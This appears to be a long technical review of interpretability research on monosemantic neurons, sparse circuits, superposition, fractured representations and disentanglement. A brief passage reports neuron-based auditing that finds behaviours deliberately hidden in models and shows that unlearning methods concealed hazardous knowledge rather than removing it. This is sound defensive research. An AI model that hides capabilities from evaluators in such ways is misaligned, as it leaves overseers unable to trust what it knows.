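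These figures aren't directly comparable. A gated neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles counts as two clean poles, although a researcher who ignored the signs would call it polysemantic. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one topic or three. Cammarata says that including weaker activations usually adds related meanings, not unrelated ones. When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He puts little weight on any single score and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

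Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison showed that the advantage of transcoder latents over neurons lies in these weaker activations. Their test on two-word phrases also suggests that a network can have clean neurons by Cammarata's standard and still represent specific phrases in a way that nobody can find by reading neurons one at a time.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

The companion study to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is more systematic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) considered three ways neurons could fail as units of analysis. Neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description, or be hard to describe precisely enough to predict their activations. The researchers tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks,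 called experts.

In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so the model depends mainly on the activations that are easiest to describe.

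Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the resulting small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit is a better way to decide whether a neuron is doing the same job in two passages than asking whether the passages look alike, because it depends on how the network processes them. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

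In the last test, AI research agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them in plain language. Given only a description, a separate model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Comparing against random text makes the test easy, however. Few random passages mention ships, so "something about ships" would probably be enough to identify the passages that activate the Titanic neuron. A harder test would instead compare them with passages about other shipwrecks, which don't activate the neuron.

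Simulating a neuron is more demanding. The model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replace the real activations with these predictions. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best restoration the test allows would lower it by 0.008. If the simulated activations lower it by 0.0058, the score is 0.0058/0.008, or about 73%. Tigges and colleagues reported this score for strong activations. The descriptions capture a good part of what the network uses the neuron for, but miss about a quarter of it.

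### Circuits made of neurons

Legible neurons would be of limited use if every behaviour needed hundreds of thousands of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs.

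Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this score, using 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts. They kept the top-ranked neurons, froze the others at their average activations and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with all neurons frozen) / (full model's score − score with all neurons frozen).

If the full model scores 4, the fully frozen model scores 0 and the circuit scores 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is calculated with only the circuit frozen, and should be near zero if the circuit contains everything important. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Circuits of SAE latents had to be about the same size to do as well.

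Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs, which Arora and colleagues attributed partly to researchers measuring the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. Only the neurons have a privileged basis, and using them made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other choice was the ranking method. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes each nonlinear step at the value it had on the current input. The network then behaves like a chain of multiplications, and a single backward pass gives each neuron's contribution. Products inside gated neurons need a correction, because a simple calculation would credit the full product to each factor. If the gate is 3 and the value is 2, each would be credited with 6. Halving the credit gives 3 to each, which adds up to the actual product of 6.

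The method also worked without matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to write for most behaviours. When the model was asked questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers found small sets of neurons that carried out intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. A much smaller project on Gemma-2-2B, *do we need sparsity afterall*, also found that neurons with large causal effects often had readable roles, such as keeping track of an entity.

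Circuits of 200 neurons may still be incomplete. The attention layers run normally in this test, so the neurons are only part of the computation. Freezing the other neurons at their averages is also a lenient test, and the work on sparse weights and VPD showed that small circuits can pass such tests without being faithful. This weakness matters less for the comparison between SAEs and neurons, because both were tested the same way.

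### Judging neurons by their outputs

Much of the earlier work described a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and uses this approach to revisit three common objections to using neurons for interpretability.

The most familiar objection is that a single neuron fires on several unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John", but an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata noticed a similar error with the Titanic neuron. Some of its seemingly unrelated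 activations predicted that the next word would be "boat", which the tool used to describe the neuron missed because it used only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This is evidence against another objection, that the network's way of representing a concept changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers.

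The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the researcher can still interpret them.

### Whether superposition occurs in MLP neurons

If most neurons have a single function, it is unclear where a language model stores the huge number of features that superposition was supposed to explain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the features are compressed in the residual stream. The claim applies to well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need superposition anywhere.

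One reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions at each position and carries information between 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each. Another reason is that superposition adds noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical dot product of about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with a reading is typically about √100/64, or 0.16. A network might still work with that much interference in the stream, but superposition in the neurons as well would add further errors at each layer. Linsefors thinks the extra storage probably wouldn't be worth the work of correcting them.

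The remaining argument comes from parameter decomposition. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition. This count may be too low, because the model became noticeably worse when only the subcomponents VPD marked as important were switched on. The missing parts could include rare mechanisms.

A model can store more facts than it has neurons, even if no neuron has an arbitrary mixture of meanings, because different facts can use different combinations of the same neurons. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 100. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes the same name to unrelated facts.

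Other researchers at Anthropic still start from the opposite view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in a context-dependent way. It also describes a problem that would remain even if every unit had a clear meaning. Units are connected through the narrow residual stream, where their directions overlap, so one unit may have a large calculated connection to another even though the two are never active together, or the connection is useless or harmful to the model. Researchers call these interference weights. A complete set of neuron labels would not show which connections matter, and it would leave out the attention layers.

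### Do the results hold for other models and texts?

Tigges and colleagues' figures on sparsity come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased.

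| Model family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This is compatible with the claim that individual neurons are legible, because a larger model may use more knowledge on each token. But a sparse set of active neurons can still be large. A full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles one token would involve more than a quarter of a million neurons, although a narrow behaviour such as verb agreement needs far fewer.

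The 92.2% figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When they ranked all the neurons together, they could match that loss by keeping 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Their neurons look very selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens. But inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

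testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, unusual tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. These are sensible tests for a safety tool, because a neuron with a clear meaning on ordinary web pages could have a different effect on a prompt designed to confuse the model.

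A plausible description can also be an artefact of the method. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Labelling the neurons of an untrained network would show how many seem to have "one main job" by chance. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline for part of their analysis, but the 90% estimate comes from an informal audit.

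Some critics think the essay's broader optimism goes too far. According to the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His figure describes current understanding, so it is compatible with Cammarata's claim, which is mostly about how much people could understand by studying neurons. But it shows how much work would remain even if the neurons are clean.

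### Using neurons without training a dictionary

Neurons have a practical advantage over SAEs because they come with the model. Nobody has to train a dictionary or collect labels, and the network computes with the neurons themselves. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then uses them for several safety tasks.

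The selected neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually outperformed them. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

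Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. The models gave fewer correct answers after this training, so testing their answers alone could have missed the difference.

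## The case that ordinary training gives bad representations

A network could be badly organised even if each of its neurons were easy to interpret. It might count pencils with one set of neurons and chickens with another, and a researcher could label both sets correctly without noticing that the network has no general way of counting. Some critics of ordinary training think problems like this are widespread. If they are right, better tools for decomposing trained networks will be of limited help, because they can't add structure that training didn't produce.

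*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem *fractured entangled representation* (FER). A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change hair colour might also change the trees in the background. The opposite is a *unified factored representation* (UFR), in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate. Kumar and colleagues compare FER to software full of copied and pasted code. The program may work, but improving one copy leaves the others unchanged.

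Two networks can agree on every output and still have different internal representations. Suppose two networks draw the same pattern, which gets brighter towards both edges, and x is the horizontal position, with zero at the centre. The first network has a unit that computes the distance from the centre, |x|, and multiplies it by 3. The second has separate units for the right half, ReLU(x), and the left half, ReLU(−x), and multiplies each by 3. Both networks output 1.5 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Raising the first network's weight from 3 to 4 raises both of these outputs to 2, so the pattern stays symmetric. If only one of the second network's weights is raised to 4, the output on that side rises to 2 while the other stays at 1.5.

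In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that this is a general problem. Fitting observed data does little to make a model keep its internal mechanisms separate, so models that match on the data can respond differently when someone edits them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Testing the hypothesis requires a network whose internal behaviour is fully visible and a good representation to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues got both from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016.

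Each picture came from its own small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). A CPPN takes the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. A hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form an image, which shows everything the unit does. The units use a mixture of activation functions, including sine waves, which produce repeating patterns, and bell curves, which produce symmetric ones.

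A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more favourites. The site then randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Its algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding, and the site never set them a target. One lineage led to a picture of a skull.

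Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. Gradient descent is the standard training method, and it repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Because it got stuck on the bred network's original wiring, they first converted that network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match every pixel. The two networks have the same architecture, so gradient descent could in principle have found the bred solution. The resulting pictures look identical.

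The two networks' hidden units look very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the units show a pattern that hasn't appeared in an earlier layer. The trained network's units show an irregular, finely detailed patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

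Kumar and colleagues also ran *weight sweeps*, in which they moved one weight through a range of values and redrew the picture each time. One weight in the bred network opens and closes the skull's mouth, another makes an eye wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. Sweeps of the trained network distort the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning and usually break its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while a weight in the trained network that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

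### Checking the comparison

Whether a sweep is "meaningful" is a judgement made by eye, and Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print. They say they tried to show both networks at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the full set so that others can check.

The mixture of activation functions is unusual, so they also trained ordinary ReLU networks on all three pictures. The skull network's hidden units did show skull shapes, but these were overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the output layer. The use of ReLU doesn't account for all of this disorder. A ReLU network needs two units to build |x|, as in the example above, but it could combine them in the next layer and reuse the result in later layers.

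A simple rotation can make a tidy network look untidy, as in the layer that mixed redness and roundness, but there is good evidence that this doesn't explain the difference between the trained and bred networks. Kumar and colleagues looked at the trained network's activations along their principal components, which made the patterns slightly tidier but still far from those in the bred network. Principal components are only one choice of axes, so the researchers also swept columns of weights along random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The bred network still produced orderly changes. A rotated version of a tidy network should have done the same, but the trained network again produced meaningless distortions.

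A more basic limitation of the experiment is that each network draws only one picture. The skull's symmetry is in the data, so a network that doesn't represent it has missed a real regularity. But the data contain no skull with its mouth open, and nothing in training rewarded representing the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that the shortest description of a single skull might have no separate control for the mouth. They also leave open whether a network trained on a huge number of skulls would discover a unified representation. The comparison therefore shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee a good representation, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained on varied data.

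### Why the bred networks are tidier

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters a lot. In the skull image's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, before there was anything like a face, and later features were built on it. Gradient descent works on the whole picture at once, so it may fit the left and right eyes separately before anything connects them. They worry that something similar happens in language models, which encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop a makeshift arithmetic just for calculus.

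Starting with small networks may also help, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which researchers used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. This suggests that having no fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

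Another difference is that people chose the pictures, and people like symmetry and recognisable objects. Users never saw the hidden units, so they couldn't select tidy networks directly. But each new picture came from a parent network with some of its weights changed. If small changes ruined a network's picture, few of its offspring would look attractive, and users would probably stop breeding from it. Picbreeder may therefore have favoured networks whose weights change the picture in ways people like, which is very close to what the weight sweeps measure. Training by gradient descent involved no such selection. The neat controls for mouths and eyes may partly reflect human taste, but this doesn't explain why the trained network computes the two halves of a symmetric skull separately.

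*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models as the breeders. The researchers repeated the weight sweeps on one AI-bred skull and displayed the weights that changed the picture most, which leaves less room for picking flattering examples. The changes were fairly smooth, and most results still looked like skulls. However, no weight clearly controlled a mouth or an eye, so this network seems to fall between the human-bred skull network and the trained one.

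The rerun shows that orderly sweeps don't require human breeders, but human taste still influenced it, because the AI models had learned from human pictures and text and were asked for images that "resemble familiar real-world objects". Earle and colleagues also point out that their skull was cruder than the original and that they used NEAT-style evolution, so the comparison with gradient descent still involves several differences at once. A cleaner test would breed networks for a property unrelated to what people recognise or find attractive.

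### Rewarding a network for being easy to model

Breeding a language model by hand is impractical. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar order to that of bred networks from gradient descent with a learned regulariser. The idea is that the hidden units in bred networks have simple, regular patterns, which a small second network, called a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), should be able to compress. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the original one on FER.

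A UFO is an autoencoder that squeezes each activation pattern through a bottleneck of two to four numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The main network trains on

task loss + λ × (mean squared error of the UFO's reconstructions),

so it does better if its activations are easy for the UFO to model. Each training step has two updates. The first changes the main network while the UFO stays fixed, and the second changes the UFO while the main network stays fixed. Unlike a typical SAE, a UFO therefore changes the network it models.

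The compression has two versions. In a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, the *per-unit* version compresses the columns, each of which is a unit's whole image in a CPPN. The *per-input* version compresses the rows, each containing a layer's activations for one input. Sheppard and colleagues call these versions intracomponent and intercomponent, respectively. Both can also work on attention weights.

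The main network could lower the error just by shrinking its activations, because smaller numbers give smaller errors. Sheppard and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each unit's activations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the batch. For example, activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 both become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

A strong penalty at the start could also keep the network from learning its task, so λ begins at zero. In the butterfly experiment, it stays at zero for 1,000 steps and then rises steadily until step 5,000, reaching 0.1 in the per-unit version and 0.3 in the per-input version.

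The UFO might also adapt to the disorder it is meant to discourage. To prevent this, it learns only from the inputs it already reconstructs best. Suppose its squared errors on four inputs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90. The last makes up 92% of the total, so an ordinary update would mostly train the UFO to reproduce the most irregular activation. If the UFO uses only the best half, it learns from the first two inputs. The main network's loss still includes all four errors, so the main network has to change. In most of the experiments, the share of inputs the UFO learns from falls to 10% during training.

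Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary training again gave mostly irregular hidden units. In successful runs with a UFO, more of the units were symmetric, and the per-input version produced many units that showed the butterfly's main shape. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Results depended on the random seed, and some runs failed to draw the butterfly properly. The evidence is pictures of hidden units, with no weight sweeps or numerical score for how good the representation is.

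The per-unit version also produced many redundant units, and redundancy is part of the definition of FER. A hundred copies of the same wing pattern are easy to compress, and the loss does not discourage them. The method encourages regular patterns directly but unified and factored ones only indirectly.

### Faster grokking

*Grokking* is when a network starts getting new examples right long after it has fit the training examples, as the transformer that learned to add on circles did. Sheppard and colleagues studied grokking on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 more than 97.

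There are 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of them and tested it on the other half every 1,000 steps, recording when it first reached 99% accuracy. With weight decay alone, this took a median of 98,000 steps over eight random seeds. The table gives the medians for runs that combined weight decay with a UFO.

| What the UFO compresses | Selective UFO | UFO that learns from every input | Random UFO that never learns |
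|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, per unit | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs grokked |
| Neurons, per unit | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| Attention, per input | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| Neurons, per input | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone, and all eight of its runs grokked within the 150,000-step limit. The selective UFO also beat both controls in every row, although the controls used settings tuned for the selective version.

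The random UFO in the last column contains no learned information about good representations, yet in the per-input neuron version it cut the median to 41,000 steps, against 31,000 for the selective UFO. Most of that version's benefit may therefore come from squeezing activations into a few dimensions. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) uses a simpler penalty of this kind, on variation outside a layer's main directions. Sheppard and colleagues report that it speeds up grokking about twofold in transformers and up to 52-fold in another type of network. Learning and selection made a much bigger difference when the UFO was applied to attention.

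Without weight decay, ordinary training took a median of 1,255,000 steps to grok, and the per-unit attention UFO reduced this to 11,000. This is a 114-fold speed-up, but the baseline was extremely slow, and only six of the eight runs with this UFO grokked within 4 million steps. All eight runs with the per-input attention UFO grokked, with a median of 16,000 steps, but only one run with the per-unit neuron UFO did.

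Comparing a UFO alone, at 11,000 steps, with weight decay alone, at 98,000, is more informative and suggests that the UFO doesn't just reproduce the effect of weight decay. But the researchers tested only one strength of weight decay, which they chose partly because it made the baseline grok reliably at around 100,000 steps. A stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

These figures also count training steps, so they leave out the extra computation for the UFO. The per-unit version needs an input slot for each of the 9,312 problems, which gives it about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times as many as the transformer it regularises. The per-input attention UFO has only about 400 weights and still made grokking 7.5 times faster, so the overhead need not be large.

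Scaling up would also be harder because the per-unit version can't provide a slot for every possible sentence, and both versions rely on short sequences in which each position always has the same role. Modular division has a neat general solution for the network to find, whereas many regularities in language have exceptions, and Sheppard and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the same pressure helps there. All eight baseline runs eventually found a general solution, so the experiment shows that a UFO gets there sooner, but not that the final representation is better.

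### Smoothness, depth and sparsity

Two other attempts from 2026 use the same kind of picture-drawing network. Kevin Xu's undergraduate thesis, which Sheppard and colleagues mention briefly, applies *total variation* to the activations. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for fine detail and low for smooth patterns. This is much simpler than training a second network, but it needs inputs with a natural layout, such as pixels. A smooth, lopsided pattern can also score as well as a symmetric one.

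In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse connections could explain the bred networks' tidiness. When they kept the wiring of a bred network and retrained its other weights from random values, gradient descent recovered some of the symmetry. They then tried to find good wiring without copying it. They repeatedly identified pairs of units in the same layer with nearly identical activations, deleted one unit from each pair and retrained the network. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

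To score the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the fraction of weights that passed.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bred on Picbreeder | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Trained, with near-duplicate units removed (best result) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Trained, with three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

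All the pruned networks had the same number of weights, so sparsity alone wasn't enough. It also mattered which connections remained. Removing near-duplicates also targets the redundancy that a UFO can leave behind. The score is crude, though, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes as easily as one with a meaningful effect.

Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly with fewer or more. The approach failed when a single network had to draw three pictures, which is a serious problem for applying it to language models. Do and colleagues suggest that pictures needing different depths push a shared network into building similar parts in several layers. They also calculate that well-organised solutions make up a shrinking share of all solutions as networks get wider. This calculation doesn't establish which solutions training finds, and Cammarata's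 image classifiers developed more specific neurons as they grew, although specific neurons can still belong to a fractured network.

### Are large models fractured?

The behavioural evidence for fractured entangled representation (FER) in large models is suggestive but partly out of date. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one.

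Kumar and colleagues interpret these failures as signs of separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. But a single unreliable mechanism could produce the same pattern if one version of the task is harder. For example, replacing words in a sentence tends to spoil its grammar, while replacing numbers in a list does not. Success is equally hard to interpret, because a model could answer every counting question correctly using dozens of separate tricks. Outputs alone therefore can't settle the hypothesis, as the skull example was meant to show.

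Studies that look inside models give more direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model tracked the board with many narrow rules, some of them specific to a few squares. Other researchers have found that language models do arithmetic with a similar collection of heuristics. But researchers have also found that models represent weekdays and colours as rings and curves, which Sheppard and colleagues count as evidence of good representations. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may come close to UFR on topics with plenty of training data and remain fractured where data are scarce. They also warn that a representation people can't interpret isn't necessarily bad.

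That suggestion would fit both kinds of evidence, but it still needs a test that measures fracture inside a large model. One option is to find the parts a model uses to count pencils, ablate them, and check whether the model can still count chickens.

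## Penalties other than sparsity

A UFO has to learn what orderly activations look like while the main network trains. Most other regularisers define the favoured structure with a fixed formula, such as a penalty on dependence between factors, on energy use or on long connections. Most of these ideas date from before 2025, and researchers originally tested them on small networks and simple images. Only some have since been tried in transformers.

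### Independent factors

Pictures of a shape might vary in brightness, size and position. A representation is *disentangled* if each of these factors affects only one part of it. If the factors vary independently in the data, it seems reasonable to look for a representation whose entries are independent too.

The usual starting point is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code, often ten numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. For each number the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. A β-VAE trains on

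reconstruction error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

where the sum runs over the numbers in the code. Each term measures how far a number's distribution is from a standard bell curve. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image costs nothing, but it is pure noise. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 costs 3.8. A large β therefore limits how much the code can hold and pushes its entries towards independent bell curves. The drawback is that the code also loses detail.

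FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on *total correlation*, which directly measures dependence between the code's entries. It compares how often each combination of values occurs with how often it would occur if the entries were independent, and it is zero when they are. If two on-off entries are each on half the time and always agree, the two combinations that occur each have a probability of ½ instead of ¼, so the total correlation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

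These penalties turned out to be unreliable. For *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, using 50 random seeds each. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify good models without labels for the true factors. Stronger penalties generally made the randomly drawn values less dependent on each other but made their means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more dependent. Better disentanglement also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

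### Why independence cannot identify the factors

Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can learn disentangled representations of arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. Any set of independent factors has infinitely many alternatives that are also independent and produce exactly the same data, but mix all the original factors together.

The proof works by building such a set. Suppose brightness and size are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

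1. Replace each value with the point on a standard bell curve that has the same percentile. A picture with brightness 0.84 and size 0.5 becomes (1, 0).
2. Plotted together, the pictures now form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating by 45 degrees moves this picture to (0.71, 0.71).
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives (0.76, 0.76).

The two new numbers are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but each depends on both brightness and size. A decoder that reverses the three steps before drawing produces the same pictures, equally often. Total correlation is zero for both codes, so the penalty gives the original code no advantage.

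This result extends the rotation problem from linear layers to nonlinear models, but it doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors. Success then depends on an assumption about the model and the data as well as the independence penalty.

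### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Collecting data in several environments can rule out the mixed code. Suppose that in a second set of pictures, brightness has three times the standard deviation of size on the bell-curve scale. The cloud is now an ellipse, and the two entries of the 45-degree code have a correlation of 0.8, while the original factors remain independent. A method that requires independence in both sets can reject this mixed code if each picture is labeled with the set it came from.

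That label is an example of an *auxiliary variable*, extra information that changes how the factors are distributed. Nonlinear models may need many environments. According to *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025), earlier proofs required 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable for n factors, or 21 for ten factors. The paper combines this approach with a second assumption, that each part of an observation depends on only some of the factors.

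Changes over time can also help recover the original factors. In a video, a ball's position depends on its previous position and speed, but probably not on a lamp's brightness. Mixing position with brightness would add dependencies between frames, so a preference for fewer dependencies favours keeping them separate. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reviews proofs of this kind and others that use deliberate interventions or several views of the same scene. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the auxiliary variables, such as the parameters of a physical system, are unknown.

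Researchers have begun to apply related ideas to language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) builds on the work on sparse changes. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between the directions of SAE latents while fine-tuning the language model to work with them, so that changing one feature should disturb the others less. The latents kept the same meanings, and another model could match text to their descriptions about as well as before. The method takes the SAE's features as given, so its aim is more modest than finding the true factors.

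### The energy cost of mixed neurons

Energy penalties use a different kind of assumption, which concerns the neurons. Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this into the loss

prediction error + β₁ Σ max(−a, 0) + β₂ Σ a² + β₃ Σ w²,

where a is an activation and w is a weight. The second term penalises negative activations, and a ReLU can replace it. The last term keeps the network from getting round the activity cost just by shrinking its activations.

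Mixing can increase the penalty because a neuron whose activation must never go below zero needs a constant offset, which raises all its activations. Suppose two neurons represent the brightness and size of a picture, each measured from its average. In one data set, each factor is either −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. In another, only one factor differs from its average at a time, so the pictures are (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1).

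Separate neurons need an offset of 1 in both data sets, giving activations of brightness + 1 and size + 1. The activations of the mixed neurons are brightness and size rotated by 45 degrees, (brightness + size)/√2 and (brightness − size)/√2, plus an offset. In the first data set, the first mixed neuron has a value of −1.41 for a dim, small picture before the offset is added, so its offset must be 1.41. In the second data set, neither mixed neuron falls below −0.71 for any picture, so an offset of 0.71 is enough. The table shows the average sum of squared activations. The rotation doesn't change the weight cost.

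| Data | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations occur | 4 | 6 |
| Only one factor differs from average | 3 | 2 |

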